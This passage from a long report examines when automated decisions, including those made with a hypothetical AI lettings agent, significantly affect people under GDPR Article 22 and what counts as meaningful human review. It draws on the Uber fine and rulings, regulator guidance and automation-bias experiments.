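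Fraud scores, by contrast, harm drivers only after the software has calculated them, through the work and fares that Ola allocated partly on the basis of such scores. A Dutch court had earlier considered a similar effect in a case about SyRI, a government system that linked databases to find likely welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect, though not a legal one. The case is weak authority because the court used this finding to assess whether the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life, and never decided whether SyRI fell under Article 22. Still, it suggests that an adverse entry in a file can have a significant effect before any penalty follows.

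### The Uber fine and short interruptions

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights group. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Uber also told drivers too little about these decisions.

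Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected fraud included needless detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It denies automating any permanent deactivation, including those for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

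Uber's point about human review bears on whether the decisions were "solely" automated, while its point about brevity bears on whether their effect was significant. The regulators evidently did not accept brevity as a defence. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority on the case, treats both temporary and permanent deactivations as significant because a driver whose account is blocked can't take rides or earn money. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also stressed how suddenly the income stopped.

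If the finding is upheld on appeal, even a short interruption can be significant when it cuts off all of someone's earnings from a platform. The ICO's draft similarly says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision, and it does not specify how long the freeze must last. Neither authority has held that every interruption is significant. A 20-minute block at four in the morning would cost most drivers very little, but the published summaries of the Uber decision set no minimum.

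Staff may also be able to reverse a decision without reversing its effect. Uber can restore an account within hours, but the driver still loses Friday night's fares. The lettings agency can move an applicant back up the list, but that does not help once someone else has signed for the flat. An agency that argues its agent's steps are harmless because staff can undo them would need to show that undoing a step also undoes the loss.

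The figure of 126 drivers has little to do with the threshold, though it may help Uber argue for a smaller fine. Article 22 protects individuals, and each of those drivers lost all their income from the platform. The figure also leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and every year except 2021.

The size of the fine is also not a good measure of how serious the authority thought the effects were, because its summary does not divide the sum between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

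Uber has appealed, and on 8 October the European Data Protection Board reported that there was still no final court decision. Uber is also contesting the Dutch authority's fines from 2023 and 2024, so this case may take years to settle.

### Whether anyone adds effects together

The Dutch authority did not need to combine the effects of several decisions, because each deactivation was serious enough on its own. The pricing ruling therefore remains the closest legal authority on how small effects add up. In that case, the effects were simple to combine because one pricing system repeatedly acted on the same driver, who gained or lost money each time.

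One of the ICO's examples may also involve small effects that add up. A system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift. The ICO says this can have significant effects, but it doesn't say whether one badly paid shift would be enough or whether it would take several. For most workers, several seems the more natural reading.

*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* proposes adding up effects across different kinds of step, such as a request for a document and a match with a court record. None of the courts and regulators discussed here has done so.

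Small effects do not all seem likely to become significant, even given enough time. If a shop's app never offers a customer a 20p weekly discount that others receive, the customer loses about £10 a year, which would not be comparable to a refusal of credit over any sensible period. But a court needs some period over which to add up the effects. For income, a month or a year makes sense because rent and bills fall due regularly. A search for a home has a natural end, when the person finds somewhere or has to leave the old place.

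A court would also have to decide whose acts to count. If five unconnected agencies each rank an applicant slightly too low, the applicant may end up with nowhere to live, though each agency contributed only a little to that outcome. Article 22 binds each controller for its own decisions, and it is hard to see how a court could hold one agency responsible for the combined effect. But if all five relied on one supplier's tenant rating, that rating could itself be the decision, as in SCHUFA.

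### Repeated small losses

Suppose the applicant tries for ten flats through the agency over two months. Each time, the agent infers that their income is irregular, which cuts their chance of a viewing from 20% to 10%. For one flat, the difference may not seem worth contesting. Over ten flats, if the chances are independent, the probability of getting no viewings rises from about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>) to about 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

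The Amsterdam court's reasoning about fares applies well here. The agency's software treats the same person slightly worse each time, and the losses are all of the same kind. A court could accept that each ranking is a separate decision and still assess the effect over the whole search.

If the agent stores its conclusion, the applicant may not need to combine the effects of many small steps to show a significant one. For example, the agent might keep the note "income irregular" in its memory and give the applicant lower priority for every flat because of it. Storing that note is a single act with a lasting effect, and the European guidelines already count a prolonged impact as a reason to consider an effect significant.

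*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* supports this by distinguishing not being selected in a particular transaction from an assessment that changes someone's standing in a system and so determines their future access to opportunities. Mike thinks that not being selected does not reach the threshold, and he gives flagging and downranking as examples of such assessments. On this view, a missed viewing would not be significant by itself, but the stored note could be. The distinction is helpful, but it leaves open how long the lower standing has to last. If the agent deletes its notes every evening and ranks everyone afresh, the applicant would again have to argue that ten separate losses add up to a significant effect.

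### A lost place in the queue

Suppose instead that a flat has 12 viewing slots. An applicant who drops from 12th place to 13th loses the viewing, but one who drops from 40th to 60th loses nothing, because they were never going to get a slot. How far a step moves someone down the list is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects them. Deadlines can work the same way. If the agent takes an hour too long to process a payslip and the last slot goes in the meantime, the applicant misses out on the flat because of that hour.

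No addition is needed here, since one step did all the damage. What matters is whether losing one viewing is serious enough.

Losing the chance of a viewing is arguably a significant effect. The ICO lists automated recruitment among its examples of similarly significant effects, and a candidate whom software rejects before the interview has also lost only a chance. The applicant's ability to look elsewhere does not seem to change this. The woman in the SCHUFA case could have tried another bank, and the Court of Justice did not treat the effect as insignificant for that reason. PPC Land also mentions an August 2026 judgment in which a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before site visits. A site visit is a preliminary step much like a viewing, although PPC Land's brief mention does not explain how the court assessed the effect.

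The main argument against treating a missed viewing as significant is that someone always misses out when there are not enough viewings. If the agency has 60 slots for 500 applicants, 440 people will go without, however carefully it chooses. If each of those outcomes counted as significant, Article 22 could apply to a great many ordinary queues. Mike's position on non-selection avoids this, but it seems too rigid when the single opportunity is rare.

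A missed viewing is probably significant for a wheelchair user who has found the only step-free flat in the area, or for a family that must move out within two weeks, but probably not for someone with a secure home and plenty of similar flats to choose from. The ICO's emphasis on context and the exclusion criterion in the European guidelines both support this distinction. The agency will often be unable to tell which applicants would be significantly affected, and in that case the ICO advises extending the safeguards to everyone.

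### Omissions that nobody records

An applicant can lose out because the agent failed to do something or did it too late, as with Ben's landlord, whom it did not chase, and his late booking form. That applicant may be just as badly off as someone the agent moved from 12th place to 13th. Neither Article 22 nor the ICO's draft requires a record of the effect, and it is difficult to prove that the effect occurred.

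The drivers had more evidence. Their fares appear on a statement, and a deactivated driver finds out as soon as they open the app. But Oxera based its estimates on rides that drivers had completed. That data can show what each ride paid, whereas a ride the software offered to somebody else would appear, at best, as idle time between two others.

An omission harms someone only in comparison with what would otherwise have happened. With 500 applicants a day, the agency could make that comparison quite easily by checking whether people with a note about irregular income waited longer for the booking form. Suppose they typically waited seven hours while everyone else waited two, and the slots were usually gone within five. The agency would then have good evidence that the delay was making these people miss viewings, although its records contained no refusal. An applicant could not discover this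 from their own file, which would show only that a form had arrived. To find the pattern, the agency would need to keep the times of the agent's messages to everyone, since a log of one person's steps has no entry for a step that the agent skipped.

An applicant who never gets a viewing may have lost out in several of these ways. Over two months, they might lose six viewings because of the stored note, two because of late booking forms, and one because of a slowly processed payslip. A court willing to add up fares because they all affect a driver's income could add up these nine losses, even though they come from different steps, because they all affect one person's search for a home. That would extend the Amsterdam ruling, which concerned a single pricing system. The extension looks modest for the six viewings lost through the note. It is harder for the other three, because the applicant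 would first have to prove that the agent's delays, and not the number of people ahead of them, caused those losses.

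## What a person must do for a decision not to be solely automated

Even if nine missed viewings amount to a significant effect, the lettings agency can argue that the ranking is not solely automated because an employee approves the list each morning. That approval takes the ranking outside Article 22 only if the employee's involvement is meaningful. Regulators have described in some detail what meaningful involvement requires, and courts have begun to ask for proof that it happened.

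### The rule against rubber-stamping

In their revised guidelines of February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* reproduces this passage and an example of a decision that is not solely automated, in which a system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding.

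The ICO turned the same idea into a list in its 2026 draft. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

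Ability and authority are separate items because an employee can have one without the other. The agency might authorise its employee to reorder the list but give them software that has only an "approve" button. Or the software might allow reordering while a manager criticises anyone who does it.

In 2018 the European authorities wanted reviewers to consider all the relevant data, whereas the ICO mentions only the data the decision "was based" on. Suppose the agent matched Ana to the court record by name alone, and the record also gives a date of birth that isn't hers. A reviewer who checks only what the agent used will find the same name in both places and confirm the mistake. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, so a British agency would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording.

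The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while a change is still possible. Older ICO guidance, which the law firm Shoosmiths quotes in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, says that human involvement should usually come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. To meet both conditions, someone has to act after the system reaches its result and before the result takes effect. A system that holds its results overnight leaves several hours for this, but an agent that emails an applicant as soon as it concludes a document is missing leaves no time unless its developer builds in a pause.

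The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. If an agency studies 50 of its 500 files thoroughly and releases the rest unreviewed, 450 decisions have no human involvement. Sampling is worthwhile because it may reveal a fault in the agent, but it doesn't change the legal position of those 450 applicants. The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part in each decision.

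### Spanish and Dutch guidance

The AEPD recommends examining a reviewer's position under four headings. The first is called "competence" but concerns authority. In the AEPD's example, a prison officer handles an inmate's parole application, and the judge's decision takes into account an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision. Under "training", the AEPD says that only a health professional in the relevant speciality can properly dispute an automated diagnosis.

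Unlike the ICO's list, the heading on independence and diligence covers pressure from the organisation. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage its staff from questioning it, limit how many results they can dispute, or make life difficult for those who do. Reviewers may also defer to the machine without any pressure. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous checks on the review process, in some cases with more than one supervisor. In the lettings agency, the pressure could come from an ordinary deadline. If the invitations have to go out by one o'clock, every file the employee stops to question delays the rest.

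The last heading covers what the reviewer needs to do the job: a procedure for stepping in, information, tools and time. For the AEPD, sufficient information includes how the organisation collected the input data and any context that the system left out, such as the date of birth in Ana's case. As an example of too little time, the AEPD describes someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That person would have to read 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible. The lettings employee has 30 seconds per file, so a ten-page file would require reading 20 pages a minute.

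The AEPD does not say how to combine the four headings. But its example of the 100 reports implies that a serious failure on one is enough to make a decision solely automated, since the reviewer may be competent, trained and well equipped but still have no time to read the reports.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its own practical guidance in July 2025 after a public consultation, and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to its summary of the responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), as well as advice on reviewers, organisations wanted to know what exactly a "decision" is, when it significantly affects someone, and what legal status the guidance would have.

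An earlier Dutch opinion covers a two-stage process, which is closer to the lettings case. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies do not need a specific law to use software to select risky cases for staff to assess. According to a ministerial answer to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), the selection may only help to establish whether to make enquiries or gather information, and there can be no consequences for the person until a human has handled the case in a meaningful way. The body must also check for discrimination before it starts and periodically afterwards.

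This works for a tax office because the software selects the people who might suffer, and a person then looks at their cases. Anyone it doesn't select gets no audit and has no reason to complain. In lettings and recruitment, by contrast, a person looks at the applicants near the top of the list, and those the software passes over lose the flat or job without anyone looking at their applications. The Dutch approach therefore cannot simply be applied to the agency's ranking, though it might cover a step that flags doubtful payslips for an employee to check.

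### The Uber deactivation ruling

On 4 April 2023, in a separate case from the one about fares and ride allocation, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's permanent deactivation of four drivers' accounts for fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence. Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. It said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud.

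The district court accepted this explanation in 2021. De Clercq reports that deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees, which the court considered meaningful. The appeal court overturned this finding for three of the four drivers, concluding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

The court's main objection was that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions. Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, and its messages to them did not specify what they had done wrong. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

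The remaining driver lost. Uber had told him what behaviour led to his deactivation, and nobody disputed that it had interviewed him beforehand. The court found that this made actual human intervention plausible.

On paper, Uber's procedure does fairly well against the ICO's criteria. Two people with the power to decide reviewed each case before the permanent deactivation, and they had instructions to look beyond the software. The Dutch district court accepted the description of this procedure as sufficient proof, but the appeal court wanted some sign that the procedure had made a difference to these drivers. A controller that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove that involvement in the complainant's own case.

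The importance of the interview is more surprising, since neither the 2018 guidelines nor the ICO's list requires a reviewer to speak to anyone. According to Shoosmiths, an Austrian ruling of September 2025 also treated discussing outcomes with the people concerned as a factor against finding the processing "solely" automated, along with training advisers to assess cases independently, routinely scrutinising results and keeping records. But an interview is only evidence of involvement. An interviewer may already have made up their mind, and a reviewer who spends an hour on a driver's trip records without telephoning him may be deeply involved. If that reviewer kept no notes, however, Uber would probably be in the same position as it was with the two employees in Kraków.

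The lettings agency's system presumably logs 500 approvals about 30 seconds apart, with no reasons and perhaps no changes. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably count this log against the agency.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with the ruling and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The far larger fine of August 2026 is less informative about rubber-stamping. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it examined, so the authority did not have to decide whether a weak review was good enough.

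### Decision support that decides

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the ICO how they use automation in recruitment. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 have committed to acting on its recommendations (ICO, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026).

Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. A typical tool gives each candidate a "fit" score based on a written application or a skills test. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, which the employers considered meaningful involvement. The ICO disagrees in its report's chapter on the subject, *Meaningful human involvement*. The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring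 candidates. Managers focused on high scorers and rubber-stamped the rejection of the others, or did not intervene at all.

In one ICO case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers, and the training says to review all the scores. In practice the manager starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each one.

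This means a manager can be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others, even when using the same tool on the same afternoon. The people whose cases get no human attention are also those with the most reason to want it. The same could happen at the lettings agency. If the employee reads the top 60 files properly and scrolls past the rest, a human has decided on the successful applicants, who don't need to challenge the result, but the decision about Ana, who is at the bottom, was automated.

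The number of applications explains much of this behaviour. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles. The ICO found that using tools for efficiency was in tension with keeping people meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate at each stage. Because employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices did not properly tell candidates about the automation.

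These findings can support only limited conclusions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* stresses that the employers took part voluntarily and that this was not an audit or investigation. The ICO names no employer and looked at processes, not at what happened to candidates. But volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, in which case practice overall would be worse than the findings suggest.

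The findings also cast doubt on how organisations describe their own use of AI. In a government survey of firms that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites these figures and notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support". It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment report weakens that inference, because it found that the label was often wrong in recruitment.

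### Six places where a person can stand

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux count even a routine mandatory sign-off as putting a human in the loop, because the process cannot produce a result without it. We can therefore conclude very little from a person's place in a process unless we also know what they can see and do there.

The table applies the ICO's criteria to six places in the lettings agent's chain.

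| What the person does | Meaningful involvement? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the agent | No | None would be enough |
| Gives it the task | Rarely | The instruction already settles the outcome for a particular applicant |
| Approves its plan | Rarely | The plan states that applicant's outcome, and the agent cannot depart from it |
| Approves selected steps | Sometimes | One of the steps determines the outcome, and the person sees the evidence for it |
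| Signs the final result | Sometimes | The person examines every applicant and can still change what matters |
| Corrects it after a complaint | No | The person would have to act before the decision applies |

The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about an actual person. Shoosmiths reaches a similar view about a council board that chooses which AI tools to buy and an officer who gives feedback to a model during training. A designer can still keep a step outside the law on solely automated decisions by writing a fixed rule for it, and the ICO counts yes-or-no questions about a candidate's right to work in the UK as fixed rules. Writing such a rule is still not involvement in the system's judgment, because the rule removes that judgment from the step. An instruction to "prefer applicants with a regular income"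 leaves the judgment with the agent, which still has to decide whose income is regular.

Giving the agent its task usually isn't enough, for a similar reason. An instruction such as "Fill this week's viewings with suitable tenants" doesn't mention any applicant. The ICO says that decisions stay within the rules on solely automated decisions where a person only inputs the data, and someone who states a general goal has even less to do with the result for Ana or Ben. If the employee instead wrote "offer Ana the Friday viewing", the employee would have made the decision and the agent would only carry it out. "Offer Ana the Friday viewing unless the court record is hers" would not be enough, because the agent would have to judge whether the record is hers, and that determines whether she gets the viewing.

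Approving a plan looks more promising. Before it starts, the agent might propose to read the payslips, search the court records, rank everyone by reliability of income and invite the first 60. If the employee deletes the court search, Ana's mistaken match never happens. But the employee would be choosing a method for all 500 applicants without knowing anything about Ana. Baum and Laux call this kind of control anticipatory, because a person limits in advance what the system may do and so shapes the process but not the individual decision. They think it may remain workable for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to correct them afterwards. They may be right, which would make plan approval a good precaution, but the ICO's test requires someone to review each decision.

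Approving an agent's plan could count as meaningful human involvement if the agent had already read the file and proposed a result. Suppose the agent plans to close the file of Cleo, who is self-employed, because her tax return is not a payslip. An employee who opens the tax return and can refuse the plan has reviewed a decision about Cleo. If the agent then changed its plan, as agents often do when a tool returns something unexpected, the software would have to stop and ask for approval again.

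Whether approving selected steps counts as meaningful involvement depends on which steps the agency selects. An approval point just after the court match would let an employee compare dates of birth and reject the match, which would be meaningful involvement in the step that determined Ana's result. It would not help Ben, who loses his viewing through twenty small findings. The British government's AI Playbook, which Shoosmiths quotes, calls for a person to review irreversible actions such as sending emails. This is sensible, but an approval point chosen on that basis might have the employee correct the wording of a reminder without seeing the inference about irregular income.

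Usually a person signs the final result, and this can be enough for meaningful involvement. In one of the ICO's recruitment examples, a tool ranks the candidates, and a recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and interview answers. The recruiter also has other material, such as CVs, and decides whether each person progresses. The ICO says that this is meaningful involvement. To match it, the lettings employee would need the payslips and the court entry on screen and enough time to read them, and would have to consider the last applicant as carefully as the first.

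Correcting a decision after a complaint does not count as meaningful human involvement, because the agency has already applied the decision. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent notifies applicants of a planned rejection and waits a week for objections. If an employee properly examines an applicant's objection before the rejection takes effect, that decision has had meaningful human involvement. Rejections of applicants who don't object have not, because nobody looked at their files.

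### Full authority over a short list

Even a conscientious final reviewer may have little influence over who gets a flat. Suppose the agency improves its process. The agent closes 40 of the day's 500 files because documents are missing, ranks the remaining 460, and shows the employee the top 80 for 60 viewing slots. The employee now spends three minutes on each file, or four hours in total, about as long as before. They have the underlying documents, can choose any 60 of the 80, and often depart from the agent's ranking.

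This employee would do well in almost any evaluation of reviewers, because they have authority, training, information and time, and a high override rate. Their decisions to turn down 20 people are human ones. But 420 applicants were ruled out before the list reached the screen, and careful review of the other 80 can't help them. Those 420 decisions are solely automated under the ICO's standard, which requires human involvement in each decision about each candidate.

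More authority would not help the employee much. The agency could let them reopen any file, but they would have no reason to open Cleo's, because nothing on the screen mentions her. Some options will also be gone by then, for example if the agent has already offered the only step-free flat to someone else.

The agent's wording can narrow the choice further. If it summarises an application as "income irregular, previous tenancy short", the employee may never learn that the irregular month was sick leave. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a system from people who form it through the system. Their example of the first kind is a radiologist who looks at the mammogram as well as the software's marks on it. An employee who reads only summaries is closer to the second kind, even if they think hard about each one, and cannot independently check what the agent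 left out.

A court could follow SCHUFA and treat the earlier automated step as the decision, even though the employee made the final choice. The Dutch government also interprets the judgment this way in a letter to the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2025). Alternatively, a court could accept that the approved list is the decision but find that the employee's review was not meaningful because they did not have all the relevant data.

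If the problem is missing data, the agency can give the employee access to all 500 files and the evidence behind the agent's conclusions, but it would also have to make time for someone to review them. If the earlier step is itself the decision, better information at the end doesn't help, and the agency has to involve a person in that step or accept that it is automated.

### Whether the test rewards token involvement

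The legal safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, so organisations have a reason to add a person to the process. The cheapest way is to add someone who does very little. Shoosmiths notes that the old ban on most solely automated decisions gave British controllers an incentive to keep their processing outside Article 22, and that adding human involvement was an important way to do so. EU controllers still have this incentive.

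Regulators say that token involvement does not stop a decision from being solely automated. The 2018 guidelines made this point when they warned about fabricated involvement. The ICO now gives employers a choice between applying the safeguards and making sure that someone is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate. It accepts that meaningful involvement "can work as its own safeguard", but only if every candidate receives it.

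This answers the argument legally, but organisations classify their own systems. The employers in the ICO's report believed that their managers made the decisions, and do not seem to have been trying to evade the rules. Because of that belief, they did not tell candidates about automated decisions, and candidates are unlikely to challenge an automated decision they don't know about. The Uber drivers learned how little the reviewers had done only after they sued, and they lost at first instance.

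Changing the incentive may do more than repeating the warning. Under the new UK rules, the agency in Leeds can admit that its ranking is automated and offer the safeguards. If 25 of the 500 applicants asked for a human review each day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take a little over six hours. Meaningfully reviewing all 500 files, at five minutes each, would take almost 42 hours. Rubber-stamping them would still take only four hours, but it carries a legal risk that the agency no longer needs to take. Shoosmiths makes a similar point about public bodies, though it also warns that the duty to explain the system's logic may strongly discourage full automation. In Dublin, if none of the three exceptions applies, the agency must either do the 42 hours of work or stop using the agent this way, so it has much more reason to pretend that its review is meaningful. The same is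 true in Leeds if the payslips reveal sensitive data.

Even when the human involvement is real, the test has only two results, so a person loses all of the Article 22 safeguards if the involvement in their case is just enough to pass. In the Amsterdam case, the driver whom Uber had interviewed was the only one who failed to obtain information about the automated part of the process. He knew what Uber accused him of and had been able to respond. But an interview does not show that the software was right about him, and he had as much reason as the other three drivers to want to know how it had reached its conclusion.

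## How well people review automated outputs

The lettings employee might have full authority, the payslips open and no pressure from a manager, and still approve the mistaken court match that puts Ana last. Regulators can require the conditions for a real review, but those conditions don't guarantee that the reviewer will notice an error. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often reviewers notice errors, first in simulated cockpits and later in hospitals, banks and software teams.

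### Two errors and their neighbours

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. If the agent matches Ana to someone else's court record and the employee approves the match although the dates of birth differ, that is a commission error. If the agent overlooks a bank statement showing that Ben's income is steady and the employee overlooks it too, that is an omission error. The employee at least has a chance to question the wrong match because it appears on the screen, unlike the overlooked statement.

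Complacency concerns how closely people watch a system, whereas automation bias concerns what they then do or fail to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems by the way people divide limited attention. Anchoring is the pull of the first figure or opinion someone sees, and a colleague's pencilled note can cause it as easily as a machine's output. Fatigue builds up over a long shift whether or not people use automation. After 400 files the lettings employee may suffer from all of these at once, and experiments rarely separate them. The distinction still affects the choice of remedy, since a rest break might cure tiredness but won't help someone who trusts the agent's judgement over their own.

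### From cockpits to risk scores

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right, so anyone who kept checking them could have caught every fault. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for those without it, according to the blog essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). Those with the aid had apparently stopped looking at the instruments, and they also followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

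Twenty years later, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone, and they judged both its accuracy and their own poorly. The score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were paid online workers, not judges, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary reviewers than about courts.

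In 2022 Green argued that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the person, but the combination gained when the person was better. This makes sense if reviewers need to know more than the system about at least some cases to tell which outputs to change. The benchmark is strict, though, because a person and an AI who do better together than the person alone still count as a loss if the AI alone does better.

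### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in the advice and know the right answer. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those who received errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses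 were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

Reading a bad suggestion probably lowered a physician's performance by more than 14 points, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error and, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so it compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy below what they had managed unaided.

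*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often, but the lettings employee can likewise expect an error after a few weeks of good results from the agent.

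Dermatologists were harder to mislead in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer and sources given by an AI assistant called CORA and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers changed to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. That is much better than blind deference, but a reviewer who abandons a correct judgment about a third of the time when the AI is wrong is hardly a dependable safeguard for the patient.

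### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers on decisions closer to lettings. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" model, which used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

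The warning did not change how often people followed the advice. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that they followed it in 55% of cases, whichever model it came from. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the recommendation about half the time, so 55% isn't strong deference. But human oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination, and it partly undid the fair model's benefits. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants also overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

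These results are a problem for any organisation that judges its reviewers by their override rate. Both groups departed from the advice often and at the same rate, although one group should have done so more. A manager looking only at the rate would have judged the two groups equally independent.

Money may explain part of this. The researchers paid participants according to how well the applicant they chose had performed, and the generic model was more accurate than the other (about 92% against 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. A lettings employee whose manager cares mainly about reliable rent has a similar motive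 to leave a harsh ranking alone.

### Reviewers who corrected the system

Some experiments are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition of harm, a pathologist adopted an erroneous prediction and did worse as a result in only 12 observations.

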